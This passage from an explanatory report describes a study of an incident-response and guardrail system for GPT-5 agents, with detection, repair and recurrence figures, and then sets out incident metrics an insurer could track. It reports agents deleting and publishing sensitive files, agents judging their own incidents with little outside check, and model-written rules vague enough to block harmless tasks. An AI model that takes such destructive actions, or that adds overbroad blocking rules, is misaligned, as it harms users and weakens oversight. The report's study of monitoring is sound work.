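The researchers tested AIR with three types of agent, all running on GPT-5. One wrote and ran code, one did household tasks in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. They compared response rules written by hand with rules written by GPT-5. The rates below for hand-written rules come from adding up the paper's per-category results.

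| Agent | Rules written by | Incidents detected | Detected incidents repaired | Guardrail prevented a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | People | 96% | Usually impossible | 94% |
| Code | GPT-5 | 85% | No figure | 91% |
| Household | People | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Household | GPT-5 | 96% | 89% | 90% |
| Browser | People | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| Browser | GPT-5 | 89% | 85% | 90% |

For the code agent, no repair was possible in 18 of the 25 categories of risky task, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online, so AIR could only try to prevent the next incident. Some of GPT-5's rules still told the agent to restore files that no longer existed. Others were too narrow or too vague. A rule against putting a metal fork in the microwave would miss other dangerous objects, while "microwave may cause a fire hazard" could stop someone from heating a potato.

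The guardrails sharply reduced repeat incidents. In a separate test, the researchers ran 100 tasks three times with the code agent, keeping and refining the guardrails after each round. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0. They fell from 67 to 5 to 2 for the household agent, and from 8 to 1 to 0 for the browser agent, which ran 50 tasks. The code agent needed only nine guardrails, so each covered several incidents. Because the agents repeated the same tasks in every round, the test is good evidence that they stopped making known mistakes but much weaker evidence about tasks they hadn't seen.

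AIR raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. By a rule of thumb for samples with no false alarms, the household agent's true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. The browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks, so it had less opportunity to trigger a false alarm. Checking increased the time for safe tasks from 27 to 40 seconds for the household agent and from 65 to 91 seconds for the browser agent.

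The main limitation for the insurer is that the agent judges its own work. In the study, people decided whether an incident had really happened, but in normal use the agent decides. That can work when the evidence is a file in the wrong folder, but a model that misread a date would probably misread it again unless the rule made it open the booking. The researchers suggest passing doubtful cases to a person, but this helps only if the agent recognizes that a case is doubtful.

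When the researchers removed the written repair steps and let the agent work out its own, successful repairs fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the browser agent, and repairs took longer. Even without an automatic system, the insurer's staff would probably also do better with a repair plan written before an incident.

An insurer could let an agent draft guardrails but require a person to approve each one, as with the agent's working notes. The approver should test each draft on ordinary claims as well as on the incident that prompted it. If a guardrail mistakenly blocks 1% of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims, handlers get 100 more reviews a month, or 20 hours of work.

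### Measuring whether lessons last

In IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still developing one. The figure covers general policies rather than incident procedures, and organisations with a recent breach may not be typical. But a company without any AI policy probably hasn't decided who should change a prompt or rule after an appeal.

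The insurer's most direct measure of its own progress is recurrence, the share of incidents whose cause it thought it had already fixed. If three of a year's 12 incidents repeat an old cause, recurrence is 25%. With so few incidents, a change from three repeats to two means little by itself, so managers should read the repeated cases as well as count them. A team could hide repeats by recording an old cause under a new name, so someone outside the team should assign the causes.

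Time to stop should run from the first wrong decision to the last. For the misread dates, this was three days. If the insurer measured from when the claims manager heard about the problem, the result might be an hour, which would hide the slow detection.

The share of corrective actions completed on time is easy to calculate but can mislead. If the insurer finishes 18 of 20 actions by their due dates, the rate is 90%, but those 18 could all be weak actions, such as reminders and prompt lines, while the two unfinished ones are the strong actions, the new form and the check against bookings. The insurer should report strong and weak actions separately, and count an action as complete only after a test shows that it works.

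It should also record the time from the first successful appeal to the general change. For Meta's cartoon this was probably about a month, and even then an outside body had to prompt the change. In the robo-debt case, almost three years passed between Carney's ruling and the government's concession in court. An insurer that took three months would send about 6,000 more declines in that time, and could estimate from its audits how many had the same fault.
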